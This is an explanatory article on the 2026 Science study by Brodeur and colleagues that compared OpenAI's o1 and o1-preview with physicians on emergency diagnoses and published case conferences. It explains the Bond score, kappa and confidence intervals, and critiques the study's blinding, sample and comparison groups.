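# The 2026 Science study comparing OpenAI's o1 with physicians on emergency diagnosis and clinical reasoning

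## Background: the model, the medical terms and how diagnostic programs are tested

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models from OpenAI with physicians in six experiments on clinical reasoning. The paper appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026, and its 25 authors work at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Harvard Medical School, Stanford University and elsewhere. The best-known experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients. At the first assessment, o1's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, or one very close to it, for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians who read the same records.

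### The models

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It uses these predictions to write its reply to a user's request (the prompt). In *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?* (2024), Adam Rodman, a historian of medicine and a senior author of the *Science* study, sees a likeness between the statistical associations between words in an LLM and the way experienced doctors store illnesses as clusters of features that go together. For example, doctors associate sudden breathlessness with one set of diagnoses and slowly worsening breathlessness with another. The likeness is a conjecture, and none of the study's six experiments tests it.

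A reasoning model such as o1 writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, while an ordinary LLM starts on its answer at once. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good solutions. When it announced the first version, OpenAI (2024) reported that its reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for its ordinary model GPT-4o. The company has not published the details of the training method. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), users see the final answer and the length of the chain of thought, but not the chain of thought itself. So when physicians in the *Science* study graded the model's reasoning, they graded the explanation in its answer,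 which may not match the steps that produced it.

The researchers tested two OpenAI reasoning models, using o1-preview, an early release of o1, in five experiments and o1 itself only on the emergency patients. For comparison, they used two older OpenAI models that are not reasoning models, GPT-4 (March 2023) in five of the experiments and GPT-4o (May 2024) in the emergency experiment. The study's preprint, the version made public before the journal accepted it, is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). It gives the dates of the reasoning models as 12 September 2024 for o1-preview and 5 December 2024 for o1. Press accounts have confused these two models. For example, Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors* wrongly says that o1-preview read the emergency records.

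At its release, o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files or images, so it worked from the typed text of each case and could not look the case up. The team used o1 through a private connection to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Eric Horvitz, a co-author, works for Microsoft.

Both models are now about two years old. The strongest public models as of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. When the paper came out, Smithsonian magazine quoted Thomas Buckley, one of the paper's two first authors, calling o1 "kind of like ancient history now in machine learning time." Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better on the same tasks, which seems likely, but they did not test any.

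### The medical terms, through one patient

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain. A nurse measures her pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, writes a few lines and decides how soon a doctor must see her. This first assessment is called triage. She may then see a resident, a doctor who has finished medical school and is still training in a specialty. An attending physician, who is fully trained and responsible for her care, then checks the resident's findings and adds a note.

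The doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain her symptoms. The list includes a clot in the lung, pneumonia, a heart attack and worsening heart failure. The clot belongs there even if it looks unlikely, because it can kill her quickly, which makes it a "cannot-miss" diagnosis. It is also easy to miss. Rodman cites emergency department studies in which doctors tested less often for a lung clot after reading that the patient had a history of heart failure. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information and too little to what comes later.

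A scan shows the clot, and the woman goes up to a ward, where an internist takes over. Internists specialize in internal medicine and treat adults in hospital wards and clinics. Emergency medicine is a separate specialty with its own training. Everyone who has dealt with the woman has typed notes into her electronic health record, the hospital's digital file on her, which also holds her laboratory results and scan reports.

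Somebody might want a second opinion at three points in her care: triage, evaluation by the emergency physician, and admission to the ward or intensive care. Brodeur and colleagues call these touchpoints, and in the emergency experiment they asked for a new differential diagnosis at each one. The two physicians compared with the model in that experiment were internists, who would normally see this woman on the ward, after someone else had made the early decisions.

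### How to score a list of diagnoses

The study's main measure for such lists is the Bond score, named after Bond, Schwartz and colleagues, who wrote *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (2012). A grader who knows the true diagnosis gives a list 5 if it includes that diagnosis and 4 if it includes something very close. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues describe the lower scores in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025). A 3 means something on the list is closely related and might have helped a doctor find the answer, and a 2 means something is related but would probably not have helped. A list with nothing related gets 1 in their version and 0 in the *Science* study. For most comparisons, the *Science* study counts scores of 4 and 5 as successes and lower scores as failures.

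Two cases from Brodeur and colleagues' preprint illustrate the scale. One patient had Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lungs and liver, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in the organs. GPT-4 listed nine other possibilities, most of them involving a surplus of one type of white blood cell, and scored 0. o1-preview listed the histiocytosis first and scored 5. The other patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. GPT-4 listed other infections, mostly of the skin, and scored 3. o1-preview listed anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and the true infection third, and also scored 5.

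As in the second case, any list in the study gets a Bond score of 5 if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on it, even if the first choice and other entries are wrong. The 67% at triage is therefore not the share of patients for whom o1's first guess was right. A longer list is also more likely to include the correct diagnosis, but the researchers kept at most five diagnoses from each participant in the emergency experiment, human or machine, which limited this advantage.

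Graders can differ over what counts as "very close". The study reports their agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The correction can be severe. When two physicians graded o1-preview's proposals for the next diagnostic test, they gave the same mark to 113 of 130 proposals, or 87%, and κ was still only 0.26, because nearly all the proposals got the top mark. Suppose that two graders gave the top mark to nine proposals in ten, picked at random, and one lower mark to the rest. They would agree 82% of the time without reading anything, and raising that to 87% would give a κ of about 0.28. (The study uses a weighted form of κ, in which graders who are one point apart count as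 closer than graders who are several points apart.)

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off a result might be because the researchers studied only a sample of cases. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Small samples give wide intervals. Bond and colleagues tested four diagnostic programs on 20 cases, and Isabel, one of the two best, averaged 3.45 on the five-point scale, with an interval from 2.53 to 4.37, or from mediocre to very good. Three of the six experiments in the *Science* study used only five or six cases.

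### Hard written cases as the test

The practice of testing diagnostic programs on difficult written cases dates to 1959, when Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published a paper on the logic of diagnosis in *Science*. They used cases from the clinicopathological conference (CPC), a form of teaching that Walter Cannon and Richard Cabot had adapted from legal education at Harvard early in the twentieth century. In a CPC, an expert receives the history and first test results of a puzzling case, reasons toward a diagnosis in front of an audience, and then learns the answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* still publishes these cases with their solutions.

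Ledley and Lusted went through hundreds of them, Rodman writes, and described how a computer might do the expert's work. Patients would enter their history on punch cards, the machine would print the possible diagnoses in order of probability, and each new test result would shift the probabilities until one diagnosis stood out. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks their article as the most important of its kind before 1960. It also notes that computers of the time processed each job in a single batch, so a program could not ask for one finding at a time.

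A complete written case suits a language model well, but it is less suitable for testing doctors because someone else has already decided what to ask the patient and what to measure. McDuff and colleagues note this limitation in their own experiment, which gave 302 of the conference cases to AMIE, a Google LLM adapted for diagnosis. They say that gathering the right information under uncertainty is a large part of diagnosis, and that their experiment did not test it.

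Researchers have tested many diagnostic programs this way. INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, imitated how one physician, Jack Myers, diagnosed patients, and its makers designed it to beat any individual doctor on the conference cases. DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR followed, and later Isabel. None became the general computer doctor that people in the 1950s had expected. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) tested an LLM, GPT-4, on 70 conference cases. Two of the three later graded o1 for the *Science* study.

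Researchers tested one early program, AAPHelp, on real patients in several hospitals. It helped doctors decide whether a patient with abdominal pain had appendicitis. By Rodman's account, operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half and deaths fell by 22%. AAPHelp was seriously limited because it dealt with only one complaint, but its trial measured what happened to patients, which scores on written cases can't show.

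Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a systematic review, reports that the completeness of QMR's lists was 22%, 30% and 89% in three separate studies. Most of this spread presumably comes from the choice of cases and the scoring method, since a program's ability does not vary that much.

That matters for the *Science* study because most of its physicians are historical controls, meaning their results come from earlier studies. The researchers themselves tested only two of the hundreds of physicians in the paper's comparisons. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), for instance, reports a randomized trial of whether an LLM improves physicians' diagnoses, and the *Science* study compares o1-preview's results with those of the trial's 50 physicians.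 Reusing old results saves a lot of work and makes large comparison groups possible, but a difference in instructions or graders can be mistaken for a difference in skill.

The table lists the six experiments. The scorers are attending internists who co-wrote the study. Brodeur and colleagues identify them by their initials in the preprint.

| Experiment | Cases | Model | Comparison group | Who scored | Physicians' results from |
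|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, each at three touchpoints | o1 | Two attending internists; GPT-4o | Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, without knowing whose list was whose | This study |
| Published case conferences | 143 cases from 2021 to 2024 (136 for the choice of the next test) | o1-preview | Physicians on 101 of the cases; GPT-4 on 70 | Kanjee and Rodman | Earlier study, by McDuff and colleagues |
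| Treatment and next steps | Five written cases based on real patients | o1-preview | Physicians with GPT-4; physicians with conventional resources; GPT-4 alone | Evelyn Bin Ling and Priyank Jain | Earlier randomized trial |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases | Six cases, kept out of print to prevent memorization | o1-preview | 25 physicians with GPT-4; 25 with conventional resources; GPT-4 alone | Kanjee and Rodman | Earlier randomized trial, by Goh and colleagues |
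| Written reasoning | 20 virtual patients from a teaching program, each in four stages | o1-preview | Attending physicians; residents; GPT-4 | Ling and Jain | Earlier study |
| Probability of disease | Five primary care cases | o1-preview | 553 practitioners (residents, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants); GPT-4 | No graders: the researchers calculated the distance from reference probabilities | Earlier survey |

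## The 76 emergency patients in Boston

Five of the six experiments used cases written up for teaching or testing. The emergency experiment used the notes that nurses and doctors typed while treating patients.

One of the patients came to Beth Israel Deaconess with a clot in the lung, improved on treatment and then got worse. The medical team suspected the drug was not working. The AI model correctly attributed the decline to the patient's history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues and which can inflame the heart. NPR's story on the study, published by Michigan Public as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, opens with this case.

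The researchers worked from the records of patients whom the hospital had already treated, so the model's suggestions could not affect anyone's care. But NPR tells the case in the present tense, as if the model had stepped in while the team was still puzzling over it, and Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* places the experiment "in a live clinical setting".

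### The patients and their records

The researchers randomly picked 80 patients from a two-week period who had arrived through the emergency department and gone on to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. They could not retrieve the data for one patient, so the preprint covers 79. The journal version covers 76.

Random selection prevented the researchers from choosing cases that favored the model. It also made the sample very different from the puzzling cases in the published conferences. o1 may well have seen published cases in training, but it is very unlikely to have seen these patients' records, which are private. That privacy also means nobody outside the hospital can regrade the lists.

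The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues lists what the record contained at each touchpoint. At triage, it consisted of the nurse's entry: age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival, first vital signs, an urgency score and a short note. The entry also already included a presumptive diagnosis.

The text for the emergency physician's evaluation came from the end of the emergency visit and contained much more information. It included the doctor's account of the illness, the physical examination, laboratory results, scan reports and a "medical decision making" section, where doctors normally explain what they suspect and why. If a resident had written the note, the text also included the attending physician's additions.

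At admission, the text came from the doctors on the ward or in intensive care. They had retaken the history, re-examined the patient and written an "assessment and plan", which usually names the most likely diagnosis and its treatment. NPR does not report at which touchpoint the model suggested lupus. The suggestion would be far more impressive if it was based on a nurse's few lines than if it was based on a full admission note.

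The team took all this text directly from the electronic record. Rodman told NPR that the study's big conclusion is that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The data were messy in that nobody had rewritten them for a test, but the researchers had selected which sections to supply, and an emergency visit leaves a fairly short record. Rodman also told Michigan Public's NPR reporter that the model would probably have done worse on the record of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

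### How the participants wrote their lists and the graders scored them

o1 and GPT-4o received each text with a standard prompt. Two board-certified internists received the same text and wrote their own lists, without seeing the patient or being able to ask anyone a question. With 76 patients and three touchpoints, each participant had 228 lists to write, which makes 912 in total. That is tedious work for a person, and an expert on the two-hundredth list may be less careful than one with a patient waiting.

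Doctors and language models write differently, so a grader could easily tell "PE, CHF, PNA" from a list of full disease names. The researchers therefore disguised the lists in three steps. A simple text-matching program extracted the individual diagnoses from each answer. A language model running on the team's own computers then spelled out the abbreviations, so that "PE" became "Pulmonary Embolism". Finally, the team put the diagnoses into a ranked list and cut it off after the fifth.

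Disguising a list can change its meaning, so Adrian Haimovich, an emergency physician and co-author, compared 100 disguised lists with their originals. The meaning was the same in 99 pairs. In the other pair, the program had turned the diagnoses into follow-up tests, and the team corrected the list by hand. At that rate, there would be about eight more such errors among the lists Haimovich did not check. The graders would presumably have noticed tests listed in place of diagnoses.

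Before scoring anything, Kanjee and Rodman each read every patient's entire record, including later visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. Where they disagreed, they met and agreed on one. They then gave every disguised list a Bond score, again separately, and resolved their differences by discussion.

If the lupus patient's final diagnosis was inflammation of the sac around the heart, caused by lupus, a list containing exactly that condition would get a 5. A list that included the inflammation but gave a virus as the cause might get a 4, and one that contained only a lung clot resistant to treatment might get a 2. The 2 would count as a failure in the study's main comparison, even though the patient did have a lung clot.

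The same two people wrote the answer key and marked the answers, which is a little awkward because misreading a record would affect both. The "true" diagnosis also depended on what the hospital's doctors had found and written down. This gives every participant some help at admission, since one who simply repeated the admitting doctor's opinion would often match a final diagnosis that came from the same chart.

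### What they scored

The table gives the number of patients for whom each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it (a Bond score of 4 or 5). The patient counts and 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the percentages that Brodeur and colleagues report. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Touchpoint | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
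|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76, or 67.1% (56 to 77%) | 42, or 55.3% (44 to 66%) | 38, or 50.0% (39 to 61%) |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 55, or 72.4% (61 to 81%) | 47, or 61.8% (51 to 72%) | 40, or 52.6% (42 to 63%) |
| Admission | 62, or 81.6% (71 to 89%) | 60, or 78.9% (69 to 87%) | 53, or 69.7% (59 to 79%) |

The text of the paper gives no percentages for GPT-4o. It reports that o1 did better overall and that GPT-4o also improved as more information became available. The preprint also reports that both language models consistently outperformed the physicians. If that also holds for the final 76 patients, o1's lead over the internists can't be due only to the step-by-step reasoning that sets it apart from GPT-4o.

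The physicians' scores don't show how often hospital doctors misdiagnose patients, because the internists had to diagnose strangers from other people's notes. A doctor at the bedside who isn't sure can ask another question or order another test. Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested humans and machines on text alone, while doctors in practice also rely on what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

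### Is the difference real?

At triage, o1's interval (56 to 77%) overlaps with those of both physicians. It is tempting to conclude that the differences might be due to luck, but overlapping intervals don't show that. The two ends of the overlap correspond to bad luck for one participant and good luck for the other at the same time, which is less likely than either alone. Even if o1 and Physician 2 had seen unrelated groups of 76 patients, a standard test on 51 against 38 would give a p-value of about 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were in truth equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant at 0.05 or below.)

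The intervals are even less useful here because everyone saw the same patients. Some patients are easy and everybody gets them right, and others are so obscure that everybody misses them. Neither kind helps to decide who is better. The informative patients are those whom one participant got right and the other got wrong:

patients only o1 got right − patients only Physician 1 got right = 51 − 42 = 9

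Many pairs of numbers would produce this nine-patient lead, with the same totals and intervals. If o1 alone was right about nine patients and Physician 1 alone about none, that is like getting nine heads in nine coin tosses, and the p-value is 0.004. If o1 alone was right about 20 and Physician 1 alone about 11, the p-value is 0.15, and the lead could well be luck.

The comparison has to use the results for each patient. Brodeur and colleagues did this with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which can allow for some patients being harder to diagnose than others. They found significant differences at triage and at the emergency physician's evaluation, but not at admission. Their statement that o1 surpassed both physicians "at each stage" is true of the raw percentages, but at admission o1 led Physician 1 by two patients.

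The statistics show how much the results might change with another 76 patients, but not with other physicians. The experiment had only two internists, and their scores differed considerably. Physician 1 beat Physician 2 by four patients at triage and by seven at each later touchpoint. At admission, Physician 1 was much closer to o1 than to Physician 2. A third internist might have scored above o1 or below Physician 2, and a sample of two cannot show how likely either would be. The experiment supports the claim that o1 did better than these two internists on early information, but showing that it does better than internists in general would require many more of them.

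### Could the graders tell who wrote what?

Rodman and Kanjee co-wrote the study, and Rodman helped conceive it, so the result depends on their not knowing whose list they were scoring. To check this, the researchers asked them to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI model, or answer "can't tell." One grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other chose it for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding was successful.

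If the 15.2% accuracy is a share of all the lists, including those where the grader did not guess, it understates how often the grader guessed correctly. That grader guessed on only 16.4% of the lists, so being right on 15.2% would mean about 139 correct guesses out of 150, or 93%. The other grader would have been right on about 28 of 51 guesses, or 55%, which is hardly better than the 50% or so expected from tossing a coin.

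The second grader's percentage cannot be a share of the guesses alone. One correct guess in 51 is 2.0% and two are 3.9%, so no whole number of correct guesses gives 3.1%. The researchers presumably calculated both graders' figures in the same way. If so, one grader recognized the source of roughly one list in seven and was nearly always right when they guessed.

This weakens the claim of successful blinding, but it probably doesn't explain o1's lead. If the recognized lists were spread evenly, they would include about 12 of o1's triage lists and 12 of Physician 1's. For bias alone to produce o1's nine-patient lead, the grader would have had to move nine of these 24 lists across the line between a 3 and a 4, always in o1's favor, and then persuade the other grader to agree. That much unconscious favoritism seems unlikely. A stricter test of blinding would have required graders to guess every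 time, because a grader who answers "can't tell" may still have a hunch.

The graders also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists, or 54%, with a κ of 0.51, which the paper calls moderate agreement. The final scores for the other 415 lists were settled by discussion. Only disagreements across the line between 3 and 4 affect the results, because scores of 4 and 5 both count as successes. If the final diagnosis is heart inflammation due to lupus, two sensible doctors could easily differ over a list that contains only "lupus flare". However, inconsistent grading affects all participants alike, so it tends to obscure real differences between them more than it creates false ones.

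### Internists in place of emergency physicians

Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, published the best-known criticism of the study the day after it came out. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (Panthagani, 2026) points out that the study did not test any emergency physicians, although many headlines said that AI had beaten them. NPR later corrected its headline. Emergency physicians often have to consider possible diagnoses with very little information. Panthagani notes that the two internists did worse than o1 at the touchpoints where emergency doctors normally take the lead, but kept up with it at admission, a stage more familiar to internists.

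The paper identifies the physicians as internists, and there is a case for choosing them. All the patients went on to internal medicine or medical intensive care, so they had the kinds of illness that internists treat every day. But triage takes more than knowledge of the illness, and emergency physicians would quite possibly have done better at that stage.

Panthagani's other main objection, which points in the opposite direction, is that a list of diagnoses can be good even if it leaves out the correct one and so fails on the Bond score. An emergency physician who sees a patient for the first time is mainly trying to find out whether the patient has something that could kill. For a patient with chest pain, the doctor will list a heart attack ahead of heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely. With room for only five diagnoses, the list may omit the correct one while including everything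 the doctor has to rule out right away.

So emergency physicians might have scored higher than the internists because of their practice, or lower because of their priorities. We can't tell which from the experiment. The effect of their priorities may be smaller in this sample than Panthagani's example suggests, because every patient was ill enough to be admitted, and few people are admitted with heartburn. Still, many conditions that require admission are not the ones an emergency doctor worries about first.

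Panthagani would rather count how often the model misses a deadly diagnosis. The study did this only in a separate experiment with written cases, where o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians. It did not do this for the emergency patients, and a model could score well on the Bond scale by naming common illnesses while missing more of the rare, dangerous ones.

Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this. They call giving a second opinion at fixed points "a proof of concept", and they note that decisions in an emergency department are mostly about who needs care first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. A correct diagnosis helps with these decisions, but doctors often have to make them without one. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure needs treatment before anyone knows the cause.

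The researchers could have compared o1 with emergency physicians without recruiting any, by scoring the diagnoses that the treating doctors had written in the patients' records. The comparison would have been rough, since those notes were written for colleagues and not as lists of five guesses for a grader. But it would have involved the right specialists, who had the advantage of seeing the patients.

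### A smaller lead at admission

Panthagani's third point is that the model relied on the emergency team's work. It did not interview or examine anyone, or decide which tests to order. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, makes a similar distinction in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He praises the paper but says that the task was to generate second opinions, which is different from making decisions in real time or managing patients.

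One reply is that the comparison was still fair, because the internists had the same notes and a second opinion by definition follows a first. But the objection affects what the scores mean, because by the end of the emergency visit a doctor had already asked the questions that seemed important, chosen the tests and written down a suspicion. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Rodman agrees that language models are good at putting together information a physician has gathered, and much worse at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient or calling people who might know more.

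The triage result is the least open to this objection, since the notes were so short, and it is also where o1 led both physicians clearly. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response to the paper that also appeared as a letter on the website of *Science*, treats this pattern as the most informative result of the experiment. The patients, the model and the physicians stayed the same, and only the amount of information changed. The letter argues that o1's advantage is concentrated where information is scarce, and that in practice no decision depends on the triage list alone, because examination and tests follow. (It also wrongly says that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of the list for 67.1% of patients at triage.)

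Most of the evidence that the gap closes with more information comes from one internist, Physician 1. Against Physician 1, o1's lead fell from nine patients at triage to eight and then to two at admission. Against Physician 2, it rose from 13 to 15 and then fell to nine. At triage, o1 missed 25 patients and Physician 2 missed 38. At admission, they missed 14 and 23. o1's proportional advantage over Physician 2 was therefore slightly larger at admission (39% fewer misses) than at triage (34% fewer).

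Several things could have narrowed the gap. When the admission note names the probable diagnosis, any careful reader will do well, which leaves little room for a lead. The internists may also have done better on admission notes because they read and write them every day. According to the letter, the Bond score also favors those who list many possibilities, which helps most when there is little information. The limit of five diagnoses restrained o1, but the physicians could list fewer, so an internist who could think of only three plausible conditions had two fewer chances to score.

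If o1 is better at thinking of possibilities when little is known, it could be useful early in a visit. If the internists did worse only because they were working outside their specialty, emergency physicians would gain little from it. Repeating the triage part with a few dozen emergency physicians, each required to name exactly five conditions, would do much to show which explanation is right.

### The patients outside the sample

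The researchers selected patients whom the hospital later admitted, but triage staff don't yet know who will be admitted. The sample therefore excluded people with problems such as sprained ankles, migraines and panic attacks who went home the same day. The 67.1% applies only to patients who turned out to need a medical bed, and the result for everyone in the waiting room could be higher or lower. The sample also could not show whether the model would overdiagnose serious illness in healthier patients. A model that suggests a serious illness for almost everyone does well when every patient is seriously ill, but it would cause needless tests and worry in an ordinary waiting room.

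The sample also left out patients who went from the emergency department to surgery, psychiatry or obstetrics. All 76 patients came from one large teaching hospital, and their notes reflect how its staff write. Brodeur and colleagues list this among the limitations and say results may differ with other diagnoses, patients or locations. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that success on Boston cases is little evidence of how the model would do with a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Faisal has an interest in this argument because he is building a competing medical model on British and European data. His example is apt, though, because even in Boston a patient with a serious head injury would probably have gone to surgeons or neurologists and been left out of the sample.

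### The patients o1 got wrong

o1 failed to come close to the right diagnosis for 25 patients at triage, 21 at the emergency physician's evaluation and 14 at admission. The paper does not describe them. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield called o1's lead at triage "a genuine gap" in comments to the Science Media Centre, but objected that there was no analysis of where or for whom the model fails. The errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or those whose illness looks unusual. In that case, Xing argues, a good average would be of limited comfort.

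Seventy-six patients are too few for some of what Xing asks for. Suppose that 15 of them did not speak English and that o1 diagnosed ten of those correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that group would run from about 42% to 85%, which is compatible with a serious problem or with none. Comparing groups reliably would take many hundreds of patients.

The researchers could describe each of the 14 misses at admission individually, without statistics. These are perhaps the most interesting failures in the study, because the model was given the admitting doctor's assessment. Either o1 failed to follow a correct assessment, or the assessment was wrong and o1 may have repeated the mistake. If it did, it would not protect against the anchoring that a second opinion is supposed to correct. It would also help to know how bad the misses were, since a list that scored 3 on the Bond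 scale might still have put a doctor on the right track, while one that scored 0 might have led to the wrong treatment.

Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use for this technology is to detect when doctors may be going in the wrong direction and warn them early. The 67.1% does not measure how well o1 would do this, because it includes all the patients whom the doctors had already diagnosed correctly. Judging o1 for this use requires knowing how often it named the right condition when the treating doctors had not, as it did for the patient with lupus, and how often it would have drawn them away from a correct diagnosis. The notes and lists for these 76 patients already contain most of what the researchers would need to calculate both rates.

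## Published hospital case conferences

In the case-conference experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had chosen to teach doctors about difficult diagnoses. The case writers already knew the diagnosis when they wrote up each case. The emergency patients, by contrast, were a random sample, and their notes were unedited.

### What a case contains

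The cases are clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. For *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), Buckley, Conci and colleagues collected all 7,102 that the journal published between October 1923 and February 2025. A modern case opens with a "Presentation of Case", which an expert called the discussant uses to reason toward a diagnosis, and o1-preview was given the same task.

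In one case from 2021, the patient had anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis. Dermatomyositis is an autoimmune disease that usually causes a rash and muscle weakness. This rare form, named after the antibody that identifies it, can damage the lungs without weakening the muscles. Without muscle weakness, the other symptoms could fit many infections and other autoimmune diseases. GPT-4 suggested ten possibilities, including valley fever (a fungal infection), lupus, sarcoidosis and parvovirus, and got a Bond score of 0. o1-preview scored 5 because it put anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis first, and it also specified the variant without muscle weakness.

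Such cases are hard because the diseases are rare, or common but with unusual symptoms. They are easier than a real patient in one way, because the person presenting the case knows the diagnosis and includes what a reader needs to reach it. Some of the clues are normal findings, such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" (swollen lymph nodes), which appear only because a doctor thought to check. When Buckley and colleagues deleted the normal findings, the models' accuracy on their first choice fell by only about 2 to 3%, so these clues don't explain much of the models' success. The format itself is a hint that is harder to remove, since anyone who recognizes it knows that the case has a solution and that the diagnosis probably isn't obvious.

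### How often o1-preview was right

o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 112 of the 143 cases, or 78.3% (95% confidence interval 70.7 to 84.8%). The correct diagnosis came first in 52% (44 to 61%). In another 28 cases, the list had something very close or potentially helpful, which brings the total to 97.9%. Only three lists contained nothing that the graders considered helpful.

The 78.3% can't be compared directly with o1's 67.1% at emergency triage, because the triage figure also counts diagnoses that were very close. The researchers also counted very close diagnoses on the 70 cases from 2021 and 2022 that Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman had used to test GPT-4. By that measure, o1-preview succeeded on 62 cases (88.6%) and GPT-4 on 51 (72.9%), with a p-value of 0.015. o1-preview did better on 17 cases and GPT-4 on five, and they tied on the other 48.

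The two graders, Kanjee and Rodman, gave the same score to 84% of o1-preview's lists, compared with 54% of the lists in the emergency experiment. Published cases are presumably easier to grade because the journal supplies a definite answer. But in this experiment the graders saw only o1-preview's lists, so they must have known they were grading an AI model. GPT-4's scores came from the earlier study, so if the graders had become slightly more generous since then, that would explain part of the improvement.

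### The physicians on the same cases

The physicians' results come from an experiment by McDuff and colleagues with Google's AMIE, in which 20 clinicians worked on 302 conference cases. Two clinicians read each case, and each first listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and standard medical references, while the other could also use AMIE. Without help, the clinicians had the correct diagnosis among their first ten suggestions in 33.6% of cases. With search engines and references, they had it in 44.4%. AMIE alone had it in 59.1%.

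o1-preview's cases overlap with that experiment on 101 cases. Its first suggestion was right in 66.3% of them, and one of its first ten in 81.2%. Brodeur and colleagues report that it beat the physicians on both measures. The clinicians' percentages above cover all 302 cases, so they are only a rough guide to how they did on these 101. Still, the gap is so large that small differences in grading or difficulty are unlikely to account for it.

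The first suggestion from o1-preview was right in 66.3% of these cases but in only 52% of the full set. If the 101 cases are all among the 143, it was right the first time in 67 of them and in only seven or eight of the other 42. Different scoring rules are a more likely explanation than such a large difference in how well the model ranked diagnoses. For instance, the comparison with the physicians may also have accepted a very close diagnosis in first place. The 52% is the safer figure for how often the model's first suggestion was exactly right.

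### Had the model already read the answers?

Most of these cases were published before o1-preview existed, so their solutions may have been in its training data, and the model might have reproduced them. To check for this, the researchers compared its results on cases published before and after October 2023, when its main training data ended. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

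That p-value is weak evidence against memorization because there were few newer cases. The percentages imply that o1-preview solved 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 10 percentage points to a drop of about 23, so the data are compatible with anything from no memorization to quite a lot. The comparison would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the model's true accuracy had fallen by about 25 points, from 80% to 55%.

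Excluding the 109 older cases, which may have been in its training data, o1-preview solved 25 of the 34 newer ones, with a confidence interval of roughly 57 to 85%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the unaided clinicians' score on the cases they were given. Memorization may have raised o1-preview's score, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the model did better than physicians.

Prior exposure to the cases could matter more in the comparison with GPT-4. All 70 shared cases were published before o1-preview's training data ended. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so most of the 70 were published too late to be included. The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues presents three cases that o1-preview solved and GPT-4 did not, including the one with dermatomyositis. All three date from late 2021 or 2022, so probably only o1-preview could have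 had the answers in its training data. This does not show that o1-preview had memorized the answers, but it makes the cases poor examples of better reasoning.

### Long lists and long test plans

The objection that the Bond score favors long lists applies here too. In the comparison on 101 cases, 15 of o1-preview's 82 successes came from a diagnosis it ranked below first. In the full set, about a third of its successes did. A doctor reading such a list still has to work out which diagnosis is right.

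The objection only slightly weakens the comparison with physicians, who could also list up to ten diagnoses and whose first suggestions were right less often than o1-preview's. It is more serious for the second part of the experiment, in which the model had to choose the next tests.

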